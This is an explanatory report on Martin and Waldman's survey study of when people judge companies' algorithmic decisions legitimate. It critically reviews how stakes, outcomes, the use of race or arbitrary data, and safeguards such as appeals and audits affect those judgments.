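# Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman on the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions

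## What was believed about fair procedure and algorithms before 2022

Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist then at the University of Notre Dame, and Ari Ezra Waldman, a legal scholar then at Northeastern University, published *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in February 2022. They ran nine surveys in the United States to find out when, if ever, people regard decisions by companies' computer programs as legitimate. Martin became dean of Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, a school of information systems and public policy, in July 2025, according to the university's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. Waldman is now a professor of law at the University of California, Irvine, and directs its Center for Technology & Justice, according to his faculty profile, *Ari Waldman*.

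An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person made wholly or partly by a computer program developed from data. A bank's program, for instance, uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Some banks let the program decide whether to lend, while others show its score to an employee who then decides. Martin and Waldman count both as algorithmic decisions. They consider only private companies and do not address whether the program uses a neural network or something simpler. In polling from 2018 that they cite, roughly six in ten people worried that such decisions would be biased and unfair, and two-thirds thought it unacceptable to use algorithms for financial scoring or hiring.

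### Two senses of "legitimate"

The management scholar Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in 1995 as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and values of some society. Tom Tyler, who studied why people obey the law, used the word more narrowly, for a "perceived obligation to comply with the directives of an authority", regardless of what one stands to gain. A driver who thinks a speed limit is silly but feels obliged to obey it, for example, grants it legitimacy in Tyler's sense but perhaps not in Suchman's.

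Tyler's definition suits police officers and judges, who give orders, but fits a music app poorly because the app only suggests songs. Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, gave another reason to prefer Suchman's broader definition, which covers the legitimacy of the body that uses an algorithm, of the process and of the single decision. The 2022 study examines the single decision, so perceived legitimacy here means how far people judge a decision to be proper and acceptable.

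A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it is morally entitled to decide, whatever anyone believes. Martin and Waldman say they do not try to show that companies have this entitlement, or that a safeguard would give it to them in a democratic society. Waldman's 2019 essay was almost entirely about normative legitimacy. He called algorithmic decision-making "presumptively illegitimate" in any society that cares about fairness and human rights, until someone shows that it reflects more than a preference for efficiency and innovation. "Legitimacy" therefore means something different in the essay than in the surveys.

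Martin and Waldman give a moral and a practical reason for companies to care about perceived legitimacy. They argue that companies owe it to customers and employees to understand their concerns, and that companies people see as legitimate keep their customers' loyalty and face less political interference. On the theory they adopt, this reputation grows out of individual decisions, so a string of rejections that look improper would eventually hurt the company as a whole.

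### What people accept from police and courts

Most of what was known about perceived legitimacy came from research on public authorities. Tyler found that people's willingness to accept an authority's decisions depends, at least in part, on whether there are procedural safeguards and whether they get a chance to be heard. This held even for people who came out worse off. Someone who loses a case after a fair hearing may still comply, because the fairness of the process outweighs their disappointment with the result. Waldman notes that, according to Tyler's own book, the effect is stronger where procedure already matters more, as in a trial.

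Among political scientists who study courts, Alex Badas argued in 2019 that people who disagree with a ruling tend to attribute it to the judges' politics, and so judge it illegitimate. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira agreed that the outcome matters, but found that people reward a court for a decision they like more than they punish it for one they dislike. They built this asymmetry into what they call positivity theory, and explained it as a bias in the court's favour created by repeated exposure to the symbols of judicial authority.

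Suppose an insurer hears a customer out and then refuses the claim. If Tyler's result carries over, the customer should accept the refusal almost as readily as a payment. If the court studies are the better guide, a good part of the gap in acceptance between refusal and payment should remain however well the insurer ran the process. The two views differ in degree, and Tyler never held that procedure was everything, but they give companies quite different advice about where to spend money. Positivity theory also fits companies awkwardly. An insurer has no robes or courtroom to draw on, and there was no strong reason to assume that customers would forgive it as they forgive the Supreme Court.

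There was less research on companies. Kimberly Elsbach's 1994 study of the cattle industry found that the public expects firms to communicate how they conform to accepted norms. A 2012 study of the oil sands industry by Finch and colleagues found that people with environmental values judged the industry less legitimate than people who favoured economic development did. Martin and Waldman took Elsbach's study as a hint that notice matters to legitimacy, and the oil sands study as a hint that outcomes matter too.

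### Safeguards for algorithms

Legal scholars turned to procedure because of the ways algorithms go wrong. A program that estimates probabilities will be mistaken about some individuals, and it may have learned the wrong thing. Waldman cites a program that researchers trained to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs, but which had in effect learned to detect snow. Colorado's benefits system issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions on Medicaid, food stamps and welfare after its launch in 2004. People affected by such errors often cannot find out why they happened, because the code is secret or even experts cannot follow it. A program built on biased records will also reproduce the bias.

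Citron (2008), a legal scholar, was among the first to propose a procedural answer, in *Technological Due Process*. American administrative law had kept two activities apart. When an agency decides an individual case it must give the person notice and an opportunity to be heard, and when it makes a general rule it must let the public take part. An automated system does both jobs at once, since whoever writes the code fixes the rule that the program then applies to each applicant. Citron's remedies included audit trails, detailed explanations, public code, systems testing and training for hearing officers on how machines fail. Others added to the list over the next decade, and Martin and Waldman took five safeguards from it:

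- Notice: the company tells people that a computer program made the decision. Nobody can object to an automated decision without knowing that it was one. Margot Kaminski, writing on European data protection law, argued for something fuller, an explanation of the "logic" behind the system.
- Impact assessment: the organisation examines and documents what its system may do to fairness and privacy. Researchers at the AI Now Institute proposed this for public agencies in 2018, on the pattern of environmental impact assessments. It should make the organisation look for harm and consider alternatives.
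- Audit: outsiders test the system's decisions, for instance once a year, to check for bias. The company then no longer marks its own work.
- Human oversight: a person supervises the automated decision, an arrangement often called a "human in the loop". Michael Froomkin and colleagues wanted it in medicine because they thought the quality of care would fall without it. Meg Leta Jones traced the idea to a European concern for human dignity.
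- Appeal: the affected person can have the decision reviewed. Deirdre Mulligan and colleagues defended this under the name of contestability, and in the 2022 study the reviewer is a board inside the company.

Those who expected these measures to make decisions acceptable relied on Tyler and on ordinary legal practice. To hold someone responsible for harm, courts need to know what happened and what precautions the person took. Records, explanations and a human who can hear a complaint make an opaque program more like the decision-makers courts are used to questioning. Waldman disliked the conclusion but conceded that the approach "makes some sense".

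The argument has a gap, however, because Tyler's finding was partly about being heard, and of the five safeguards only an appeal plainly gives the affected person a hearing. A notice informs people without letting them respond. An audit or an impact assessment may happen without their knowledge, and a human supervisor may never speak to them. Someone who applied Tyler's finding strictly would have expected appeals to make decisions seem more legitimate, but would have had much less basis for predicting the effect of the other four safeguards.

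Ethicists were divided too. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht suggested in 2020 that offering justifications for algorithmic decisions could give people grounds to see them as legitimate. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that people may accept an algorithm's decision because a complex system is hard to question.

### Rules that companies help to write

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the main reason to doubt that procedure would work at all. Her book *Working Law* (2016) is about Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination at work. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so companies' compliance staff decided what it meant in practice. They created training sessions, weak policies and powerless diversity offices, and framed the law around the company's interest in running smoothly and limiting legal risk. As these structures spread,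 judges came to treat them as best practice and accept them as evidence of compliance. Companies had in effect helped define the law that bound them, which Edelman calls legal endogeneity.

Waldman applied the argument to algorithms in 2019. He argued that a company can use an impact assessment as a paper trail against people who say the system harmed them. Published source code is of little use to someone who cannot read it, and a human in the loop has only as much power as the company gives them. Regulators who have imposed such procedures may also consider their job done. Waldman saw behind all this a political philosophy that puts efficiency above other values and lets engineers decide who wins and who loses. He proposed that independent experts test whether the systems themselves comply with values such as equality and privacy, and that nobody deploy a system that fails. His model was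 the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis systems and found the most errors for darker-skinned women.

This remedy is close to one of the five safeguards. Waldman objected to audits that serve as a procedural badge and proposed independent scrutiny with consequences. The audit described in the 2022 surveys is an annual check by an external firm to ensure that automated decisions are not biased, with no stated consequence if the system fails. A respondent could reasonably have understood this as either kind of audit.

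Edelman wrote about compliance staff, judges and policymakers. Whether ordinary people see through an empty procedure is a separate question, on which Waldman seems to have changed his position. In the essay he drew on Paul Butler's criticism of *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 Supreme Court ruling that gave poor defendants a right to a lawyer. Butler argued that the right lent an unjust system a "veneer" of legitimacy and discouraged people from looking deeper. Waldman feared that procedural rules for algorithms would do the same, which implies that such rules earn more public trust than they deserve. In 2022 he and Martin used Edelman to suggest the opposite, that people who see the rules as a product of corporate self-interest may give a company no credit for following them. Deciding between these views required data. Waldman had ended the essay by calling for empirical work on when, if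 ever, people accept the decisions of algorithms, and he mentioned in a footnote that he had begun some.

Martin (2018), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, argued that algorithms are never neutral, because they create moral consequences and can strengthen or weaken people's rights. Developers also decide, when they design a program, how much of the decision to leave to people. On Martin's view, a firm that shuts people out of a decision takes on responsibility for what follows. If developers build a hiring tool whose ranking the recruiter cannot question, they cannot blame the recruiter for a bad hire. The argument is about who ought to answer for a decision, and it does not settle whether the public would think better of a company that kept a person involved.

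### The nearest earlier test

By 2020 researchers had measured whether people find algorithmic decisions fair or trustworthy, but few had asked about legitimacy. The closest precedent was Starke and Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, which reported an online experiment run in April 2019 with 572 members of a volunteer panel. All participants read a short text on how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. The only difference was who they were told had made the decision: politicians alone, an algorithm alone, or politicians who passed an algorithm's suggestion.

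Respondents then used five-point items to rate whether citizens had a say, whether the process was fair and appropriate, whether it would achieve its goals and whether they accepted the decision. The algorithm alone scored about half a point below the politicians on citizens' say, and the mixed arrangement scored about a quarter of a point below them. The mixed arrangement did as well as the politicians on the fairness of the process and on acceptance, while the algorithm alone scored about a third of a point lower. Starke and Lünich had expected the algorithm to score higher than the politicians on achieving goals, but it scored lower there too, even though the budget was identical. The effects were modest, and the panel was not representative (59 per cent had a university-level education).

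This was encouraging for advocates of human oversight, since putting politicians back in charge of the final step removed most of the damage. It may not tell us much about companies, though. Voters elect politicians but not the employee who oversees an insurer's claims program, and an EU budget does not single out one person for a refusal. Starke and Lünich also kept the outcome fixed, did not vary the data behind the decision, and offered no appeal. They therefore could not say whether process, outcome or data matters most to people, which is the question Martin and Waldman set out to answer.

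### What Martin and Waldman expected to find

Writers such as Cathy O'Neil had argued that "pivotal" decisions deserve the most attention. Martin and Waldman drew on this argument to predict that the more a decision matters in someone's life, the less legitimate people would find it to leave that decision to an algorithm. They expected a good outcome to raise perceived legitimacy, a gain they call a legitimacy dividend. They also expected a loss of perceived legitimacy, or legitimacy penalty, when a program relied on something that should have no bearing on the decision, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

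Martin and Waldman also made three predictions about procedure. They expected any safeguard to make a decision seem more legitimate than having none, and stronger safeguards to have a larger effect. They expected a strong safeguard to reduce the legitimacy lost through a bad outcome. But they expected no safeguard to eliminate the loss from using race or an arbitrary factor, although some legal scholars had assumed that good procedure could make even that acceptable. The first prediction comes more or less directly from Tyler. Martin and Waldman set out Edelman's argument just before stating this prediction, but his argument gives more reason to expect that safeguards would add no legitimacy, and they wrote no hypothesis to that effect.

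## The study's design and its findings on stakes, outcomes and data

Martin and Waldman tested their predictions with a factorial vignette survey. Each respondent rated a series of short scenarios, or vignettes, built from one template with details that software filled in at random. Because the details varied independently, Martin and Waldman could estimate how much each one affected people's judgement by comparing the average ratings of vignettes with and without it. They also argue that the method makes it harder for respondents to pose as more ethical than they are, since several details change at once and respondents give each vignette only one rating. That may be true for most of the details, but it is less convincing for race, which few respondents would miss.

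### The vignettes

In one sample vignette, a computer program decides which songs a music app suggests, using the listener's predicted preferences and interests. The listener then hears songs quite unlike the ones they enjoy. Their race and ethnicity played a part in the decision. The listener also learns that an outside firm audits the system every year to make sure its decisions are not biased.

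The template could produce five decisions, each with a good and a bad outcome:

| Decision | What the program used | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online ads | Predicted preferences and interests | Ads for well-paying jobs | Mostly ads for poorly paying jobs |
| Music suggestions | Predicted preferences and interests | Songs like those the user enjoys | Songs totally unlike them |
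| Video removal | Past and predicted behaviour | The video stays up | The platform removes the video |
| Hiring | Predicted success in the job | A grocery store hires the applicant | The store does not hire the applicant |
| Insurance claims | Likelihood that the policyholder will fight the claim | The insurer pays in full | The insurer does not pay |

Martin and Waldman first asked 1,024 people how critical each decision was in someone's life or in society. Respondents rated ads and music lowest and hiring and insurance highest. The main results therefore compare hiring and insurance, the pivotal decisions, with ads and music, which this report calls minor decisions.

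The sentence beginning "It turns out" contained one of three data factors: the day of the week, the person's race and ethnicity, or the person's online activity, searches and purchases. Online activity was the comparison case. Some vignettes also described one of the five safeguards.

Respondents then rated the statement "This decision is legitimate" by moving a slider between "Strongly Disagree" and "Strongly Agree." The software recorded the slider's position as a number from −100 to +100, which respondents could not see. A 50-point drop on this scale is a quarter of its length.

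All the findings depend on that one statement, and respondents were given no definition of "legitimate." They could take it to mean fair, lawful, or within the company's rights. Waldman and Martin concede in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, their 2022 companion study of government decisions, that some of the variation in responses to that study could reflect different understandings of the word. The ambiguity matters most for race, because someone who took "legitimate" to mean "lawful" would give a race-based hiring decision a lower rating just from knowing about discrimination law.

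### Nine surveys instead of one

Researchers who use this method normally put all their factors into one survey. Martin and Waldman worried that a factor as striking as race would overwhelm respondents and affect how they saw the other vignettes. So they ran nine surveys over four months, each with a different combination of details, and some respondents saw no mention of race.

| Survey | Decider | Details added to the decision | Respondents | Ratings | Average rating | Effect of a pivotal decision |
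|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Outcome, data | 412 | 10,300 | −17.11 | −25.68 |
| 2 | Program | None | 384 | 9,600 | 25.53 | −47.20 |
| 3 | Program | Outcome | 417 | 10,425 | 14.14 | −10.62 |
| 4 | Program | Data | 517 | 12,925 | −14.05 | −46.59 |
| 5 | Program | Safeguards | 520 | 13,000 | 18.58 | −28.25 |
| 6 | Program | Data, safeguards | 469 | 11,725 | −11.38 | −39.34 |
| 7 | Program | Outcome, data | 538 | 16,140 | −20.65 | −23.30 |
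| 8 | Program | Outcome, data, safeguards | 470 | 14,100 | −9.84 | −19.06 |
| 9 | Program | Outcome, safeguards | 500 | 15,000 | 19.26 | −6.51 |

Together the surveys had 4,227 respondents and 113,215 ratings, or 25 ratings per person in the first six surveys and 30 in the last three. Within one survey, chance alone determines which vignettes mention race, so a gap in ratings can safely be attributed to race. A comparison between two surveys also depends on the two groups of respondents being alike. The groups were broadly similar in sex and age, but several of the study's most interesting results rely on such comparisons and deserve less trust than the rest.

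All the respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were in the United States, had approval ratings above 95 per cent on earlier tasks, and received $1.60 to $1.80 for about ten minutes' work. Martin and Waldman dropped people whose ratings hardly varied, a sign that they were clicking through without reading. The sample does not represent the country, but Martin and Waldman say they are testing whether ideas are related, for example whether using race lowers perceived legitimacy, and do not claim to measure the average opinion of Americans.

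This is a good defence of the direction of a large effect, but a weaker one of its exact size. If race lowers a decision's rating by more than 40 points among Mechanical Turk workers, it would be surprising if it had no effect among everyone else. Relationships can also differ between groups, however. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran a RAND survey experiment with 5,000 people chosen to represent the US population. The gap by which respondents rated algorithms below humans was larger among White non-Hispanic respondents than among Hispanic or non-White respondents. Martin and Waldman's published description of their samples gives sex and age but not race, so readers cannot check whether the effect of race on ratings depends on the respondent's own race.

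The paper's very large test statistics seem to be calculated as if every rating were independent, although each person gave at least 25. This hardly matters for the significance of a 40-point effect, but it could matter a good deal for an effect of two or three points.

### Stakes

In Survey 2, respondents learned only which decision a program was making. They rated minor decisions about 51 points on average and pivotal ones about 4, a gap of 47.20. Respondents in the other eight surveys also rated pivotal decisions lower on average, as Martin and Waldman had predicted.

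The gap was larger, however, in the surveys that left out the outcome, a pattern the paper does not discuss. Pivotal decisions lost between 28 and 47 points in those four surveys, and between 7 and 26 in the five that stated the outcome. People who hear only that a program decides insurance claims may think of the claims it will refuse. If so, part of what looks like an objection to automating important decisions is an expectation that the decisions will go badly.

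The insurance vignette is also a problem because its program predicts whether the policyholder will fight the claim, which suggests that the insurer pays only people who would make trouble. Many readers would object to this whatever the stakes and whoever was deciding. The published regressions pool insurance with hiring, where the program predicts something sensible, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 47 points comes from importance and how much from an objectionable criterion.

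The companion study of government decisions used the same slider and found a weaker form of the same tendency. Respondents rated parole decisions made by a program 13.55 points lower than decisions about which potholes to repair. Every vignette in that study included an error rate, so respondents again had information besides the stakes.

### Outcomes

In Survey 3, which added only the outcome, a bad outcome lowered perceived legitimacy by 43.90 points on average, but the size of the drop differed greatly between minor and pivotal decisions.

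The Survey 2 ratings, about 51 for minor decisions and 4 for pivotal ones, are rough baselines for what people think when they do not know how a decision turned out. In Survey 3, minor decisions averaged 50.21 with a good outcome and −9.31 with a bad one, so a good outcome added nothing to the baseline and a bad one lowered it by about 60 points. Pivotal decisions averaged 23.19 with a good outcome and −3.49 with a bad one, a gain of about 19 points and a loss of about 8. These gains and losses are approximate because the baselines come from different people in a different survey. The steeper fall from good to bad outcomes for minor decisions is more secure because it is measured entirely within Survey 3.

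People seem to take for granted that a music app will suggest songs they like. Martin and Waldman suggest that minor decisions look easy to get right, so a bad result is an unpleasant surprise. Another explanation is that the bad outcomes differ in kind. An app that plays songs you dislike has failed at its job, but a store that rejects an applicant may have chosen correctly, and the vignette includes no information about the applicant's qualifications. A fairer test would compare the bad songs with the rejection of a plainly qualified applicant.

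The prediction about stakes also fails for decisions with bad outcomes, where respondents rated the pivotal ones slightly higher than the minor ones (−3.49 against −9.31). The lower average for pivotal decisions in this survey comes entirely from decisions with good outcomes.

For pivotal decisions, a good outcome raised perceived legitimacy more than a bad one lowered it, the same asymmetry that Gibson and Caldeira described for courts. Martin and Waldman take this as a sign that positivity theory may hold only for important decisions. Since companies lack the courts' symbols of authority, the pattern, if it is real, probably needs another explanation. Perhaps people already half expect bad news from a program that handles insurance claims, so getting it changes their opinion less.

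These findings concern imaginary applicants and listeners, and respondents had nothing to gain or lose. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied real but minor decisions. In 39 courses at a German university, 329 students received coursework topics. Some were told that an AI had allocated the topics and others that their lecturer had, though the actual process was the same. Students found the allocation about equally fair whichever they were told, but those who liked their topic found it much fairer. The researchers asked students how favourable the result was rather than assigning good and bad topics at random, so students annoyed by the process may also have rated their topic lower. Even so, the result matches Survey 3's finding that outcomes matter a great deal, this time among people with something at stake.

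### The day of the week and race

Survey 4 added the type of data as a factor and left out the outcome. Using the day of the week lowered perceived legitimacy by 35.31 points compared with using online activity, and using race lowered it by 46.57. The effect of a seemingly irrelevant factor was thus about three-quarters as large as that of one that suggests discrimination. Much of the objection may be to irrelevance itself, although the survey did not ask people for their reasons. The day of the week can also be relevant, since a music app might sensibly suggest different songs on a Friday night, and the pooled figures do not show whether respondents made an exception for music.

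The average rating fell by nearly 40 points between Survey 2 and Survey 4, from 25.53 to −14.05. Some of that fall comes from the use of online activity, which was supposed to be the neutral comparison case, though Martin and Waldman attribute the fall to arbitrary factors. Minor decisions that drew on online activity were rated about 39 in Survey 4, compared with 51 for minor decisions in Survey 2, which mentioned no such factor. For pivotal decisions, the ratings were about −8 and 4. Using people's searches and purchases therefore seems to lower ratings by about 12 points by itself. Similarly, government programs in the companion study were rated 8.33 points lower when they used data from people's browsing instead of data gathered for the purpose. The penalties for race and the day of the week would probably look larger if they were measured against a case that mentioned no extra data.

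The outcome also mattered much less when race was mentioned. A good outcome averaged 33.23 points without any mention of race and −34.18 with it, while a bad outcome fell from −4.07 to −43.59. The gap between good and bad outcomes therefore shrank from about 37 points to 9. Respondents rated a favorable decision based on race much lower than a refusal that didn't mention race. These figures again come from different surveys, but a slightly different group of respondents can't explain a 67-point fall.

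The vignettes do not specify whether race counted for or against the person. A respondent who read that a store had hired someone partly because of their race might have thought of affirmative action, favouritism towards white applicants, or nothing in particular. The strongly negative rating averages over all these interpretations, so it cannot show how people would judge a program that used race to correct an earlier bias.

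### Human deciders

Survey 1 described decisions made by people without a program. It had the same outcomes and data factors as Survey 7, in which a program decided, so the two can be compared:

| | Human (Survey 1) | Program (Survey 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | −17.11 | −20.65 |
| Pivotal decision | −25.68 | −23.30 |
| Bad outcome | −12.92 | −15.19 |
| Day of the week | −31.28 | −32.22 |
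| Race | −40.26 | −42.39 |

The program rated about three and a half points lower than the manager on a 200-point scale, and all the penalties were nearly the same for both. Martin and Waldman do not draw this comparison or report a test of the difference, but their tables suggest that the penalties are hardly specific to algorithms. People object to a rejection based on race, and it seems to matter little to them whether a manager or a machine was responsible. In the companion study, which surveyed 305 people about human deciders and 294 about programs, people penalized humans more than programs for mistakes. Each extra ten percentage points of errors lowered the rating by 14.84 points for humans and 10.80 for programs.

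Other research found that people judge decisions more harshly when an algorithm makes them. Treyger and her colleagues at RAND described a well-qualified applicant who did not get a job, and varied whether an algorithm or human-resource staff had made the assessment. When the algorithm decided, 65.3 per cent called the process unfair, against 23.4 per cent when the staff did. For an eligible person wrongly denied unemployment benefits, the figures were 70 and 41.5 per cent. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 53 studies in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* and also found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and trust them less.

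The difference may come from other details in the scenarios. About two-thirds of the vignettes in Surveys 1 and 7 mentioned race or the day of the week, which could have lowered the ratings of both humans and programs so far that little difference remained. The RAND scenarios had no such factor and explained at some length how the assessment worked. RAND also asked whether the process was fair, while Martin and Waldman asked whether the decision was legitimate. None of the nine surveys described a human making an ordinary decision with no extra data, the natural counterpart to Survey 2. The tables are therefore good evidence that people penalize the use of race equally in humans and programs, but much weaker evidence that they see the two as equally legitimate when nothing has gone wrong.

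### Rating a decision and choosing a decider

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority chose the human in every country. Briefly describing the human's expertise raised that majority by three percentage points, describing the algorithm's data lowered it by eleven, and describing both lowered it by eight.

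This looks like a contradiction of Surveys 1 and 7, but the two kinds of study measure different things. Respondents in Survey 7 read only about programs, and those in Survey 1 only about people, so nobody had to compare them. A choice forces the comparison and records which side wins without recording by how much. Suppose that everyone finds a human decision two points more legitimate than the same decision by a program. Separate ratings would show a trivial gap of two points, while a forced choice would show 100 per cent in favour of humans. A large majority for human deciders is therefore compatible with nearly equal ratings. (It does not explain away the RAND result, since those respondents also judged one decider at a time.)

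Choices also vary more than the six-country result suggests. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, an earlier study that they call highly preliminary, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) found people about equally divided. In *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by Brookings, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe a survey of about 4,000 people, 52.2 per cent of whom chose the algorithm. Respondents knew something about the price, speed and accuracy of each option, and these strongly affected their choices. Stakes mattered less: 56 per cent wanted a human to decide on a traffic fine of several hundred dollars, while 56.4 per cent preferred an algorithm for awarding a coffee-shop gift card. Even for a bank loan, 58.4 per cent chose the algorithm. The effect of importance was much smaller than the 47 points in Survey 2.

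*Ruled by robots* (Luhan, 2024) reported an experiment in which people chose whether a person or an algorithm would decide their pay for a set of tasks. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64 per cent favoured an algorithm, but participants were generally happier with the decisions that people made.

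## Notices, audits, human oversight and appeals

Surveys 5, 6, 8 and 9 added one of the five safeguards to the vignettes in a single sentence. Martin and Waldman chose these five partly because they range from lax to robust, and expected more robust safeguards to lead to higher ratings.

They measured every other safeguard against notice. The table shows how many points a decision gained or lost when the company offered something other than a notice:

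| Compared with notice | Survey 5 (decision only) | Survey 6 (data) | Survey 9 (outcome) | Survey 8 (outcome and data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +4.54 | +1.10 | +8.33 | +1.65 |
| Audit | −3.01 | +1.40 | +2.96 | +2.15 |
| Human oversight | −6.49 | −2.78 | −0.44 | +0.28 |
| Impact assessment | −6.58 | −1.83 | −4.61 | −2.02 |

In Survey 5, an appeal made decisions seem more legitimate than notice did, while human oversight, audits and impact assessments did worse than notice. Martin and Waldman call this a surprise and conclude that only the appeal, the most robust safeguard they studied, makes decisions seem more legitimate. The other surveys support this conclusion unevenly. Human oversight does almost as well as notice once respondents know the outcome, and audits do slightly better than notice in three of the four surveys. Only impact assessments do worse than notice in all four.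 In Surveys 6 and 8, where most vignettes mention race or the day of the week, none of the differences from notice, including the appeal's, is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Some of this may be because the sentences leave a lot out. Respondents learn that a company did an impact assessment, but not what it found or whether anyone changed the program as a result. They learn that a professional oversees the decision, but not whether this person can overrule it. Only the sentence about appeals describes something the affected person can do, so the appeal's lead is what we would expect from Tyler's work on being heard.

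### What an appeal repairs

An appeal raised perceived legitimacy mainly when the outcome was bad. Decisions with a bad outcome averaged −4.07 without an appeal and 17.89 with one, while decisions with a good outcome rose only from 33.23 to 35.83. The gap between good and bad outcomes was about half as large with an appeal. A bad outcome with an appeal still rated about 15 points below a good outcome without one.

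Martin and Waldman do not say which surveys they are comparing here. The averages without an appeal are consistent with Survey 3, which mentioned no safeguards, so the 22-point gain probably compares two different groups of respondents. The 8.33-point gain within Survey 9 is more reliable because it comes from a single survey. It is smaller partly because it is measured against notice and partly because it averages good and bad outcomes. If an appeal added between zero and three points to good outcomes, an average of 8.33 implies a gain of roughly 14 to 17 points for bad ones, which is still most of the 22-point gain.

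Appeals may not be the only safeguard that reduces the effect of a bad outcome. A bad outcome lowered perceived legitimacy by 43.90 points in Survey 3 and by 27.43 in Survey 9, where presumably only about a fifth of the vignettes offered an appeal. Even if the appeal had eliminated the drop in those vignettes, the average drop would still have been about 35 points. Either the other safeguards helped too, or the respondents in Survey 9 were more forgiving.

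An appeal raised ratings much less when the program had used race than when it had used the day of the week. The average rose from −21.87 to −13.12 for the day of the week, but only from −34.09 to −31.94 for race, a change that was not statistically significant. A second comparison, in which respondents also knew the outcome, shows a larger increase for race-based decisions, from −34.18 to −24.59 when the outcome was good and from −43.59 to −33.17 when it was bad. But most of this increase of about ten points probably has little to do with appeals, because within Survey 8, which included the same factors, an appeal averaged only 1.65 points more than notice. Ratings of race-based decisions stayed far below zero in both comparisons.

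It is also somewhat unclear who hears the appeal. The vignette mentions "a review board", but the paper's discussion section describes "a formal appeal to a human decision maker". Most respondents probably imagined people on the board. But none of the nine surveys varied the reviewer, so the results cannot show that people value having a human reviewer rather than having the decision reviewed again.

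Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) varied the reviewer in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants read that a bank had rejected a loan application from a fictional customer, Kim, who wanted to buy a house or go on holiday. In one version, Kim could not contest the decision. In another, Kim could object and send more information, and the same system would reassess the case. In a third, Kim could ask a different human to make a new decision from the original information. Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, with no significant difference between them, whether or not a human had overseen the original decision. In an exploratory analysis, however, participants considered the human review more ethical.

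This supports the finding on appeals, with two reservations. The study measured fairness rather than legitimacy, and allowing an appeal raises its fairness score partly by definition. Procedural fairness was the average of seven items, one of which was whether the decision could be corrected, and the appeals had by far their largest effect on that item. Ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 to −0.81 with the first kind of appeal and −0.65 with the second, on a scale from −3 to +3. Participants recognised that the bank might change its decision but still did not think Kim had much of a say. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

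People may want an appeal mostly for the chance of a better result. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer human reviewers because they expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This finding concerns preferences, and someone can prefer a reviewer they hope to sway without thinking the decision more legitimate. But it fits Martin and Waldman's data, where an appeal added almost nothing to perceived legitimacy when people already had the outcome they wanted. If this explanation is right, any legitimacy gained by offering appeals probably won't last once customers learn that a company's appeals board never overturns a decision. Martin and Waldman's vignettes cannot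 test this because they end before anyone appeals.

### Safeguards compared with none

Martin and Waldman predicted that any safeguard would do better than none. Comparisons with notice cannot test this, because notice is itself a safeguard. Their nine surveys do, however, contain four pairs that differ only in whether the vignettes included safeguards:

| What else respondents knew | Average without safeguards | Average with a safeguard | Difference |
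|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only (Surveys 2 and 5) | 25.53 | 18.58 | −6.95 |
| Outcome (Surveys 3 and 9) | 14.14 | 19.26 | +5.12 |
| Data (Surveys 4 and 6) | −14.05 | −11.38 | +2.67 |
| Outcome and data (Surveys 7 and 8) | −20.65 | −9.84 | +10.81 |

Ratings were higher with safeguards in three of the four pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Martin and Waldman's statement that notices and impact assessments "either have no impact or carry a legitimacy penalty". Their regressions show only that ratings were lower with impact assessments than with notices.

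If each of the five safeguards appeared equally often in Survey 8, decisions with only a notice had an average rating of about −10, roughly ten points higher than decisions in Survey 7, which had no safeguard. Decisions with an impact assessment, the safeguard with the lowest ratings, were still about eight points higher than those in Survey 7. Under the same assumption, the averages in Survey 5 were about 21 for a notice and 25 for an appeal, compared with 25.53 in Survey 2, which didn't mention safeguards. So when respondents knew nothing about the outcome or the data, an appeal only brought the rating back to where it would have been without any mention of safeguards.

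One possible explanation is that a safeguard makes people suspect a danger. Someone told only that a program picks songs has little reason to worry until they learn that the company hired a professional to oversee it, whereas a safeguard can only reassure someone who already knows that the program used race and refused a claim. This is a guess, and because each pair compares different people, differences of three to seven points could reflect who happened to take each survey. The 11-point gain in the last pair is harder to explain that way. It suggests that safeguards of several kinds help somewhat when a decision already looks suspect, but not enough to make people approve of it.

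Notice is also an odd baseline because every vignette about a program began with the statement that a computer program made the decision. Respondents learned from the notice only that the affected person would know this too, so the surveys do not measure how people react to learning that a program was involved. In 13 experiments that Schilke and Reimann published in 2025, disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. Trust differs from legitimacy, but this result is a reason to doubt that a company gains anything from a notice alone.

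### Human oversight of government programs

In their companion study, Waldman and Martin found a clear benefit from human oversight, which had done poorly in Survey 5. Each vignette described a government decision in which the organisation notified citizens that a program made the decision, hired a professional to oversee it, or did neither. Compared with notice, oversight raised the rating by 11.08 points, while doing neither lowered it by 23.02.

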